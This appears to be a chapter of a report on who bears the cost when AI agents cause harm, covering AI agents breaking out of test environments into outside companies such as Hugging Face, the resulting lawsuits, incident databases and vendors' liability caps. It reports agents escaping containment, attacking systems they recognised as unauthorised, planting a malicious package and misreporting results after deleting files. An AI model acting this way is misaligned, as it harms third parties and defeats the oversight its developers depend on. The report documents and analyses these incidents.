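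An agent can disclose that it is an AI without revealing who operates it. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduces an email from a self-described autonomous Claude instance that said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its rules forbade it to claim to be human or use its operator's identity. If the email is accurate, the agent could follow these rules without Schneier knowing whom to hold responsible.

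A person who screens messages before they spread takes on much of the work those messages create. In September an "automated security researcher" called Eve sent reports, some in several versions, to oss-security, a mailing list about flaws in open-source software. The moderator, Solar Designer, reluctantly approved three because he couldn't rule out that they had some value, so the list's readers had to judge whether they did (*AI slops from Eve*, 2026).

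## Break-ins at outside companies by AI agents under test

When an AI developer tests its own agents, it can't blame a separate user or vendor for what they do, because it trained the model, set the task and ran the test. It's also clear who ran the agents, whereas outsiders never learned who ran MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people.

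### Ten days from intrusion to admission

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. To see the models' full ability, it left off the safety filters that its products use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of the tasks may have no known solution, and agents stuck on them left their isolated environment to look for answers elsewhere. The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face was an unrequested action, because OpenAI had asked only for attacks on practice targets and no outsider induced it.

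On 9 July an agent took control of a customer's application hosted by Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. It found no answers there but kept its access as a base for later attacks. On 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's servers and spread through several of its systems over that weekend. About 700 agents took part, according to a complaint summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

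Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to OpenAI, its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

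The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, but in OpenAI's published account, OpenAI notified Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed first that it had been broken into, and OpenAI found out days later.

The reported harm was limited. The agents reached internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services, but the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and apologised to its users for the disruption. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says some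 agents also copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Neither company has published the cost of the intrusion.

OpenAI's post says that the incident did not affect "OpenAI customer data", which does not cover the Hugging Face customers who were harmed. Xinhua also leaves out the word "OpenAI" when it reports this statement, so the statement seems to contradict the five datasets.

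### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models drove the intrusion. The post presented the episode as a partnership with Hugging Face and closed with a friendly quotation from that company's chief executive, Clément Delangue. Other AI executives wanted more detail, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the intrusion on 23 July. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study the risks of AI systems, published an independent report the same day.

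By then OpenAI was saying that the incident "should never have occurred". It admitted that in late May an internal team had seen an agent break the rules by reaching the internet. Security staff dealt with a related incident on 5 July, and testing then resumed. The leaders who handled the July incident had not understood what the earlier signs meant. OpenAI later calculated that monitoring it already used on other work would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These admissions, like Replit's and Railway's, are stronger evidence than the company's promises of improvement.

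OpenAI also stressed that its agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed", and described them as fixated on solving a test. This rules out the worst accusation, that an employee ordered a hack, but like the defence of MJ Rathbun's operator, it does not rule out carelessness. OpenAI's position is arguably weaker, because Rathbun's operator had asked for bug fixes, whereas OpenAI had asked for attacks, switched off the usual safeguards and already seen agents leave their test environment.

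One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others called the activity unethical and refused to join. A person who did the same as the first agent would have trouble claiming a misunderstanding. But legally an agent has no guilty knowledge of its own, so the plaintiffs have to show what people at OpenAI knew.

### What Hugging Face asked for

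Delangue made two requests on 25 July, after meeting OpenAI executives, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted OpenAI to release the complete records of what the agents had done, so that other researchers could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for people who use Hugging Face to build cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out that he wasn't asking for cash. He also didn't present the sum as an estimate of his company's losses, so it was closer to a contribution to a public cause than to compensation.

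OpenAI partly met the request for records. It contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page account, which Fortune (2026) described in late July, and OpenAI's August post quotes many of the agents' messages. But OpenAI chose which messages to quote, so readers can't use them to answer questions that OpenAI didn't think of or preferred to avoid. METR and Redwood Research provided a partial check on that selection.

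There is no public record of a grant of the computing power, though OpenAI and Hugging Face may have reached a private arrangement. OpenAI did admit Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models' cybersecurity abilities. This had some practical value, because Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work and it had to use an open model on its own machines.

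Delangue told CNN on 31 July that he was having "good conversations" with OpenAI and called it a good partner, but insisted that the attack was a crime. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought he was hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight a leading AI company in court. That explanation became less convincing in September, when the chipmaker Nvidia announced it was buying Hugging Face for $13 billion. The purchase gave Hugging Face a different reason for restraint, since Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI among Nvidia's major customers.

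In one respect Hugging Face would have been a stronger plaintiff than the users who lost files. It had not chosen to use OpenAI's agents, so a liability cap in a customer agreement would probably not limit its claim. California's hacking statute lets the owner of a computer sue for losses, including the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, but only if the access was knowing. A negligence claim would not require knowing access, but in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) the state's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas well recover purely financial losses. Hugging Face would probably have to argue that the agents had damaged its property, for instance by compromising servers that it then had to rebuild.

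### The non-profit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI's company and its foundation in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not sued. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes him as blaming "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction.

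LASST relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. LASST claims that OpenAI acted unlawfully by violating the hacking statute. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, took or used data from them, and introduced malicious code. In its reports, OpenAI conceded most of what the agents did, so the main dispute is likely to be whether OpenAI acted knowingly.

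*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding a truth one suspects. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. The published record shows that some staff knew of earlier escapes, but not that anyone knew agents were inside Hugging Face at the time. California's AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST must still prove that a person had the required knowledge.

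LASST's claim of unfairness depends less on what anyone knew. LASST alleges that OpenAI makes outsiders pay for its unsafe decisions, and cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority. The argument is intuitively persuasive because Hugging Face had to pay for forensic work after an experiment it had no part in. But California courts have used several tests of unfairness, so the result is hard to predict.

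Before a court considers either claim, LASST must show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the intrusion. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sue after diverting staff time to counter an unfair practice. OpenAI could reply that LASST exists to brief people about dangerous technology. The court would then have to decide whether the intrusion caused LASST a loss or only changed the subject of its usual work.

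LASST seeks court orders and its legal fees, but not damages, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't offer private plaintiffs. One order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. The law already prohibits this, but breaking a court order would expose OpenAI to extra penalties. Because the order covers only knowing access, it would not have applied to the July intrusion if OpenAI is right that nobody there knew about it. A second proposed order, against unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm, would do more to change how OpenAI runs its tests.

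OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the intrusion "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit". The lawsuit appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its own rogue systems, according to CNBC, as cited by Constantin.

### California's lawsuit

State officials had been pressing OpenAI for information before California sued. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced one joint demand. It says OpenAI had "released" the model, but OpenAI says the main model was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. This error matters for blame because a company that releases a faulty model shares control of it with users, whereas OpenAI controlled this one throughout.

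California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the same two defendants on 16 November 2026. He represents the public, so unlike LASST he doesn't have to show a loss of his own. His complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that a machine ran out of control. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that it also blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

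Bonta's claim under the Unfair Competition Law alleges, in part, that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He can try to prove this by comparing what OpenAI said with what it did, without showing that anyone knew agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI's August report helps him because it describes warning signs that went unheeded. OpenAI could answer that its assurances were honest when it made them, or too general to mislead anyone.

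The other claim is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a whole community shares. Polluting a river is a traditional example. One break-in at one company hardly fits this definition, so Bonta argues that the danger is continuing. He alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint.

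American courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance applies. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a judgment against former makers of lead paint that had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to opioid marketing. The California precedent helps Bonta, but it concerned paint that was already in people's homes, and much of the harm he fears has yet to happen.

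He asks the court to stop the alleged practices, make OpenAI give up any profits from them, and end the nuisance. He also seeks restitution and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties for two defendants would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement separately could produce far more. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after a judge counted its deceptive marketing communications about pelvic mesh as separate violations.

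The two lawsuits could change how OpenAI tests its agents, but Hugging Face would probably receive none of this money. Civil penalties go to public funds, and restitution returns what a defendant took from people, such as customers' payments. Hugging Face's losses were the money it spent on forensic specialists and staff time, none of which went to OpenAI.

OpenAI's reply to California was milder than its reply to LASST. Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the company's response extensive and transparent, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. Neither case had a reported ruling by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven.

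### Anthropic, Meta and Google

The other labs' disclosures support Pusateri's point that the problem was not limited to OpenAI. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, explains that the models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where strangers could have installed it.

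In these cases, the models were closer to faithfully following a bad instruction. They had permission to attack simulated targets and had received false information about which targets were simulated, so more of the fault lies with whoever set up the tests. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to get past the restrictions on their environment before they could reach Hugging Face, and some of them recognised that the company was not part of the exercise.

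Anthropic nevertheless judged its models' behaviour misaligned, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which do not include a separate incident that British government testers reported. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it could have defended itself more easily by blaming only the misconfiguration. Calling the models misaligned also does not shift blame away from Anthropic, which trained them.

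Meta and Google made briefer admissions. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that Meta had confirmed such a break-in. In September, the Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Four companies had similar accidents, but they may all still have been careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tugs at the time had none. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The similar accidents do help OpenAI answer the charge that its culture was uniquely reckless, but they also make the next break-in easier to foresee, at OpenAI or anywhere else.

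### Why the companies confessed but did not pay

Amazon had blamed "user error" when its coding agent Kiro reportedly caused an outage. A similar denial would have been riskier for the AI developers, because outsiders held some of the evidence. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, published a description of the attack and called in law enforcement. OpenAI's agents had also used four accounts on other services, and OpenAI needed to warn the owners so that they would not remain exposed.

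Admitting a break-in also had benefits for the developer. OpenAI's July post describes the intrusion as evidence of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invites defenders to apply for access to its models. Unlike a deleted customer database, a break-in shows that the product is powerful, even though it also shows carelessness. A developer that publishes first can also choose the words people use to discuss the event, such as "misalignment" or "warning shot" instead of "negligence" or "crime".

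If California's figures are right, the companies were not fully open. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's exposed credentials. By November, according to Bonta, OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control. The two descriptions may cover different kinds of event, and OpenAI's review had just begun in July. But the companies were generally most open about incidents that someone else could have revealed.

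Much of LASST's complaint against OpenAI draws on the reports that OpenAI itself and METR published. A company's lawyers might well conclude from this that the next report should be shorter, which would be bad for everyone else because outsiders cannot reconstruct these incidents without the developer's records.

OpenAI admitted that its models caused the harm, but that did not commit it to paying compensation. In a single sentence of the reply to LASST, Pusateri accepted that the incident was serious and rejected legal liability. OpenAI could have made Hugging Face a goodwill payment without conceding liability, since California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using such a payment to prove it. Fear of creating evidence is therefore a poor explanation for why OpenAI didn't pay. A better explanation is that nobody with a strong claim insisted on payment. Hugging Face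 wanted records, computing power and a working relationship, and paying one victim would have encouraged others to ask for money.

The smaller victims had less bargaining power. They include the owners of the five datasets, the customer whose application on Modal became a base for attacks, and the holders of the four accounts. Each may have lost little, perhaps a few hours spent changing passwords and checking files. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services involved but has not publicly offered money to any of them.

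## What collections of incidents can and cannot show

Several groups have gathered hundreds of cases of AI agents failing. These collections are useful for learning how agents fail, but, like a single case, they can't show how often agents take unrequested actions. None of them systematically records who paid for the damage, so they also can't show how often the people harmed get their money back.

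### Building the Agent Incident Registry

For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, up to 5 September 2026 and found 602 candidates. Many events appeared more than once under different headlines, so the researchers compared identifiers, dates, titles and quotations and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record covers one event or vulnerability, however many people it affected, so a malware campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as one deleted database.

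Every record needs a working link and a supporting word-for-word quotation. The researchers set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. One person assigned or settled the labels, such as whether an attacker was involved, and a second person checked all 487 records. The second reviewer could see the existing labels, so the check could catch mistakes but couldn't show whether two people working separately would choose the same labels. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it a commercial interest in how risky agents appear.

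The registry separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. The Replit deletion counts as realised harm because a customer lost data, at least for a while. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak information. This counts as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

In 92 of the records, no adversary triggered the failure, and 87 of those involved realised harm. This group is the closest match to unrequested actions, but it covers more than those. The registry's breakdowns imply that only 38 of the 92 involved a generative AI agent that itself acted, and 34 of these caused realised harm. Most of the others concern physical machines that don't use generative AI, presumably vehicles and robots.

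Even a small collection of incidents can expose a gap in safety testing. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a security test with 1,054 cases, and found that every case relies on an instruction planted by an attacker. Passing the test therefore doesn't show how an agent behaves when nobody is attacking it. The registry can reveal this gap even if it is incomplete, because one real example is enough.

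### Why 24% is not a failure rate

A generative agent acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. The 24% is a share of published reports, many of which security researchers wrote to describe weaknesses before anyone was hurt. It isn't the rate at which agents cause harm, because the registry doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

Of the 336 records, 242 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only three of those involved realised harm. Of the other 94, 83% did. The overall share, about 24%, therefore depends mostly on the proportion of each group in the collection. If agents had behaved the same but researchers had published twice as many harmless demonstrations, it would have fallen to about 14%.

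Kumar and colleagues tested how much the share of records with realised harm depended on the sources included. Across all 336 records, the share was 24%. One independent research site supplied 75 of the records, none with realised harm, and leaving it out raised the share to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. Both the 24% and the 40% describe what people chose to publish, so the higher figure is not a better estimate of the danger.

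Autonomy may make AI systems more dangerous, but the same problem prevents these records from establishing it. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about AI assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but nearly all the assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with fewer than half of the autonomous ones. When the researchers adjusted the full catalogue so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of reports, the share with realised harm ranged from 34% to 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy.

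Growth in the number of incidents is just as hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count combines how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report it. If the use of coding agents tripled in a year and journalists became twice as likely to cover a deletion, the count would rise sixfold even though the agents were no more dangerous. A count of genuine incidents does set a minimum for how many occurred.

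### Reports of damaged files

News coverage misses most incidents involving ordinary users, but some of these users file bug reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government list of vulnerabilities. The paper excludes cases where the user explicitly requested the destructive action.

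The researchers classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated impact. They labelled the first 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its work. Their impact figures cover the 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks, excluding any for which the relevant fact was unknown.

In 42% of these reports, the harm extended beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Someone who starts an agent in a project folder accepts some risk to the project, but has less reason to expect damage to personal files elsewhere on the disk.

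Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of reports, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and lied in 11%, for example by inventing test results. The researchers' word "lied" may be too strong, because a false statement doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. The figures also suggest that the long confessions in the Replit and PocketOS cases are unusual. A confession is more likely to reach the news because it makes a better story than an agent silently moving on.

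Users could not fully recover their losses in 40% of the reports where the outcome was known, and recovery took substantial effort in another 29%. But the owners of all three production databases got their data back, partly because a company held a copy and perhaps also because the owners had an audience that their suppliers wanted to satisfy.

The study by Zhong and colleagues comes closest to counting who was at fault. It found that the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, the model to 168 and the user to 105, with many reports counted under more than one. In 80 of the user cases, the user had let the agent act without approval. The researchers attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts, but others could attribute it to carelessness. The researchers also built a file system to fix the weaknesses they identified in harnesses, so they had some reason to look for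 faults there. The figures are counts of causes and don't establish who was morally at fault or legally liable.

Claude Code appears in 97 reports and OpenAI's Codex in 61, but these counts don't rank the products because the study doesn't adjust for how many people used each one or how readily they posted about problems.

### Two databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor cover all kinds of AI. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two in 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents, while the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. Much of this gap probably comes from how the two are compiled.

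People submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group them into incidents. A group of 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

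According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and the monitor uses language models to determine which AI-related events count as incidents or hazards and to write the summaries. It gathers coverage of an event for four days and is likely to treat a later article as a separate event. A lawsuit filed months after a deletion could therefore become a second incident in the monitor, whereas the database's editors would normally attach it to the first.

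The OECD's incident records and the AI Incident Database can both preserve an early, mistaken account of a loss. In the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, a language model wrote that the deletion led to "permanent data loss", although Jason Lemkin had recovered his records. The AI Incident Database keeps a copy of a Cyber Security News article on PocketOS, written before the company got its data back, that predicted recovery would take weeks. Editors may add a note about later developments, but their guide doesn't require one. Losses tend to look worst in the first few days, so adding up the damage in these records would probably overstate the total for the cases they contain.

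The OECD acknowledges that its monitor captures only a subset of incidents, so its analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, uses the data to track media coverage.

### No collection records who paid

A third public collection, AIAAIC, covers AI incidents and controversies. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, and reports that neither collection records who bore the outcome or whether anyone could undo it. The other collections don't record this information either.

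| Collection | Contents | Closest information to who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 events and vulnerabilities | Size of the financial loss, too rarely known to analyse |
| Zhong and colleagues | 290 reports about files | Whether the user could recover the files |
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents | Optional information on responses, which can include compensation and lawsuits |
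| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Type of harm and who was affected |

An incident's title can misdescribe a payment. AIAAIC used the word "fined" in its title for a case in which Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report containing AI errors. Unlike a fine, which punishes wrongdoing, a refund may only mean that the customer didn't get what it paid for.

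The AI Incident Database has tried to record how companies respond to incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents from the database and found 163 reports tagged as responses, spread over 48 incidents. Only five were official, proactive statements by a developer or deployer. Many of the others either quoted a company answering a journalist or regulator, often to blame the user or another company, or described how victims and lawmakers had reacted.

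Richards and colleagues did not find that companies answered for incidents more often when their identity was known. The same organisation had built and deployed the AI in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. This is weak evidence about accountability, because many of the tagged responses came from someone other than the companies involved. It does show that a company named in an incident record can't be assumed to have been held responsible.

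Without payment records, nobody can calculate what share of victims received compensation or tell whether vendors pay businesses more readily than home users. The collections could look the same whether vendors quietly refund 5% of serious losses or refund 60% and require customers to keep quiet. So the lack of known payments for deleted personal files is only modest evidence that vendors don't pay. Court judgments would be easier to find, but the OECD had only planned to add them to its monitor.

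Companies' financial reports don't always show whether an AI incident cost them money. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Where a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether the incident had cost it nothing or the company had not reported the cost.

### Which cases go missing

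According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident must pass six filters to enter a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and keep a record. The record must then reach somebody willing to report it, and the database's maintainers must pick up the report and consider it relevant. If each filter let through half the cases, only one in 64 would appear. The real proportions are unknown and surely differ from case to case.

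An incident is more likely to be reported and recorded when the affected customer has a large following. Lemkin and Jer Crane posted to audiences that included journalists, and both soon heard from a chief executive. A customer with few followers might have received neither press coverage nor a quick recovery. The best-documented cases may therefore make vendors look more responsive than they usually are.

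Collections of incidents miss cases in which somebody paid under a private settlement, such as a refund given on condition of silence. Large group lawsuits in the United States are an exception, because a judge has to approve the settlement in public. Wang and colleagues mention one such settlement, in which Apple, without admitting liability, paid $95 million over claims that its assistant Siri had recorded private conversations. The case of an individual who lost a folder of photographs is unlikely to leave a similar public record.

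Other losses go unreported because nobody notices them. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately, but that figure leaves out harm that nobody discovered. The 8% who remained unaware are in the data only because security researchers found the problem, typically a leak of passwords or other credentials. If an agent deletes an old document and reports success, its user may not find out until she needs the document years later.

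The overlap between collections gives a rough idea of how many incidents they miss. Wang and colleagues took 20 incidents from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from a similar overlap between two catches. If both lists had sampled the same pool of incidents independently, the pool would contain about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6), compared with the 30 on the two lists combined. But both lists rely heavily on the press, so they aren't independent and the estimate is probably too low. The estimate also can't account for incidents that nobody published.

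The bias may also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes how public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. According to the paper, underreporting is probably much the stronger effect. A fall in recorded deletions might therefore reflect only a drop in news coverage.

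Mandatory reporting could correct some of this, but existing laws are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, the European Union's AI Act required reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. California's law applied only to a few leading developers and to events such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. A professor's deleted syllabus would almost certainly fall outside both laws, and neither requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive.

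## Goodwill refunds and contractual limits on liability

Incident collections don't show who paid for a loss, but the terms of service that users accept before starting an agent commit vendors to paying little. None of the users whose files or databases an agent deleted appears to have sued. Without a claim, they get whatever the vendor chooses to give them, and the terms cap what they could demand.

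### What users agree to

OpenAI assigns responsibility to the user most directly. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover its personal agents, called Dots, and similar features. "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf," OpenAI writes. Users must also set suitable limits, review what the agent does and raise any mistaken purchase with their bank or payment provider. If a Dot had bought the unwanted coffee machine, OpenAI could refer the shopper back to her bank, which may treat the purchase as authorised.

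Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, in force since 8 October 2025, make individual users responsible for all "Actions", which include changing software and processing data. Users also agree not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. They can usually check a deletion only after the file is gone, so this condition makes more sense for something like a drafted letter.

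Jer Crane was using the coding tool Cursor, since renamed Grok Build, when an agent deleted PocketOS's database. The *Terms of Service* for individual users from Anysphere, Cursor's maker, state that anyone who lets the tool run code automatically assumes all the risks, expressly including data loss. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* has the same clause for businesses. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, records that Anysphere added a broader warning in June 2025, a month before the Replit deletion, making users bear all the risks of using the tool's suggestions.

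The cloud infrastructure company Vercel told customers that it had updated its terms to clarify "shared responsibility" for actions that AI takes on their accounts, according to a notice reposted on a web-hosting forum. The update covers other companies' tools as well as Vercel's own.

Users can still argue about what these clauses mean. An agent that buys the right machine at a poor price has arguably acted on the user's behalf, but one that deletes files it was told to leave alone arguably has not. Courts often read an unclear term against the company that wrote it. Anthropic tries to prevent this in its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses, by stating that neither side counts as the drafter.

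OpenAI, Anysphere and Anthropic all supply their products "as is", so they make few or no promises about how well the products work. OpenAI and Anysphere make a limited exception for businesses. In an agreement dated May 2025, OpenAI promised that its services would conform to their documentation in all material respects, and Anysphere makes a similar promise. If the documentation states that an agent asks before deleting anything, a business whose agent didn't ask could claim a breach. Crane complained that Cursor had advertised guardrails, but an advertisement may not count as documentation. Anthropic's business terms contain no comparable promise about performance.

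The companies also exclude some categories of loss. Anthropic excludes indirect losses, and its examples include lost profits, revenue and data. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, also exclude lost data. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 lists lost profits but not lost data, so a business might argue that the cost of rebuilding a database is a recoverable direct loss. An Anthropic customer making the same argument would first have to show that the exclusion of lost data covers only the indirect consequences of losing it.

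A customer who wants to enforce any remaining rights usually has to go to arbitration, where a private, paid arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. Anthropic's American business customers must first try to settle the dispute for 45 days, then argue it before a single arbitrator in San Francisco. They also give up the right to join a class action. OpenAI's individual users must first negotiate for 60 days. They can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and can still sue in small claims court.

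Some of these documents have changed since the best-known deletions. According to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, OpenAI replaced its May 2025 business agreement with a version effective from 1 January 2026. A ConductAtlas summary of the new version, written by an AI model in August 2026, still describes a liability cap of twelve months' payments. The archive also lists Anthropic's business terms, dated 17 June 2025, as still in place in October 2026. It lists Cursor's terms for individuals as effective from 13 January 2026.

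### A $150,000 loss on a $200 plan

Suppose a small firm has paid $200 a month for an agent for at least a year. The agent deletes the firm's records, and the firm loses $150,000 in rebuilding costs and business missed in the meantime. If the vendor's terms cap its liability at twelve months' fees, the vendor owes at most $2,400, or 1.6% of the loss. The table applies the published caps to the same firm.

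| Terms | Liability cap | Most the firm could recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, businesses (June 2025) | 12 months' fees | $2,400 | 1.6% |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | 12 months' fees | $2,400 | 1.6% |
| OpenAI, individuals (January 2026) | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $2,400 | 1.6% |
| Anthropic, individuals (October 2025) | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $1,200 | 0.8% |
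| Anysphere, individuals (January 2026) | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $1,200 | 0.8% |

A firm can fall under the terms for individuals without noticing, because Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Pro subscriptions even when an organisation uses them. That would halve this firm's maximum. Liability for beta services is even more limited. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap it at $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less, and Anysphere accepts no liability for its own beta services.

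These amounts are the most the firm could recover, and it would still have to prove that the vendor broke a promise or was careless. Even then, the exclusions for lost data and profits could reduce its claim to nothing, and a lawyer could easily cost more than $2,400.

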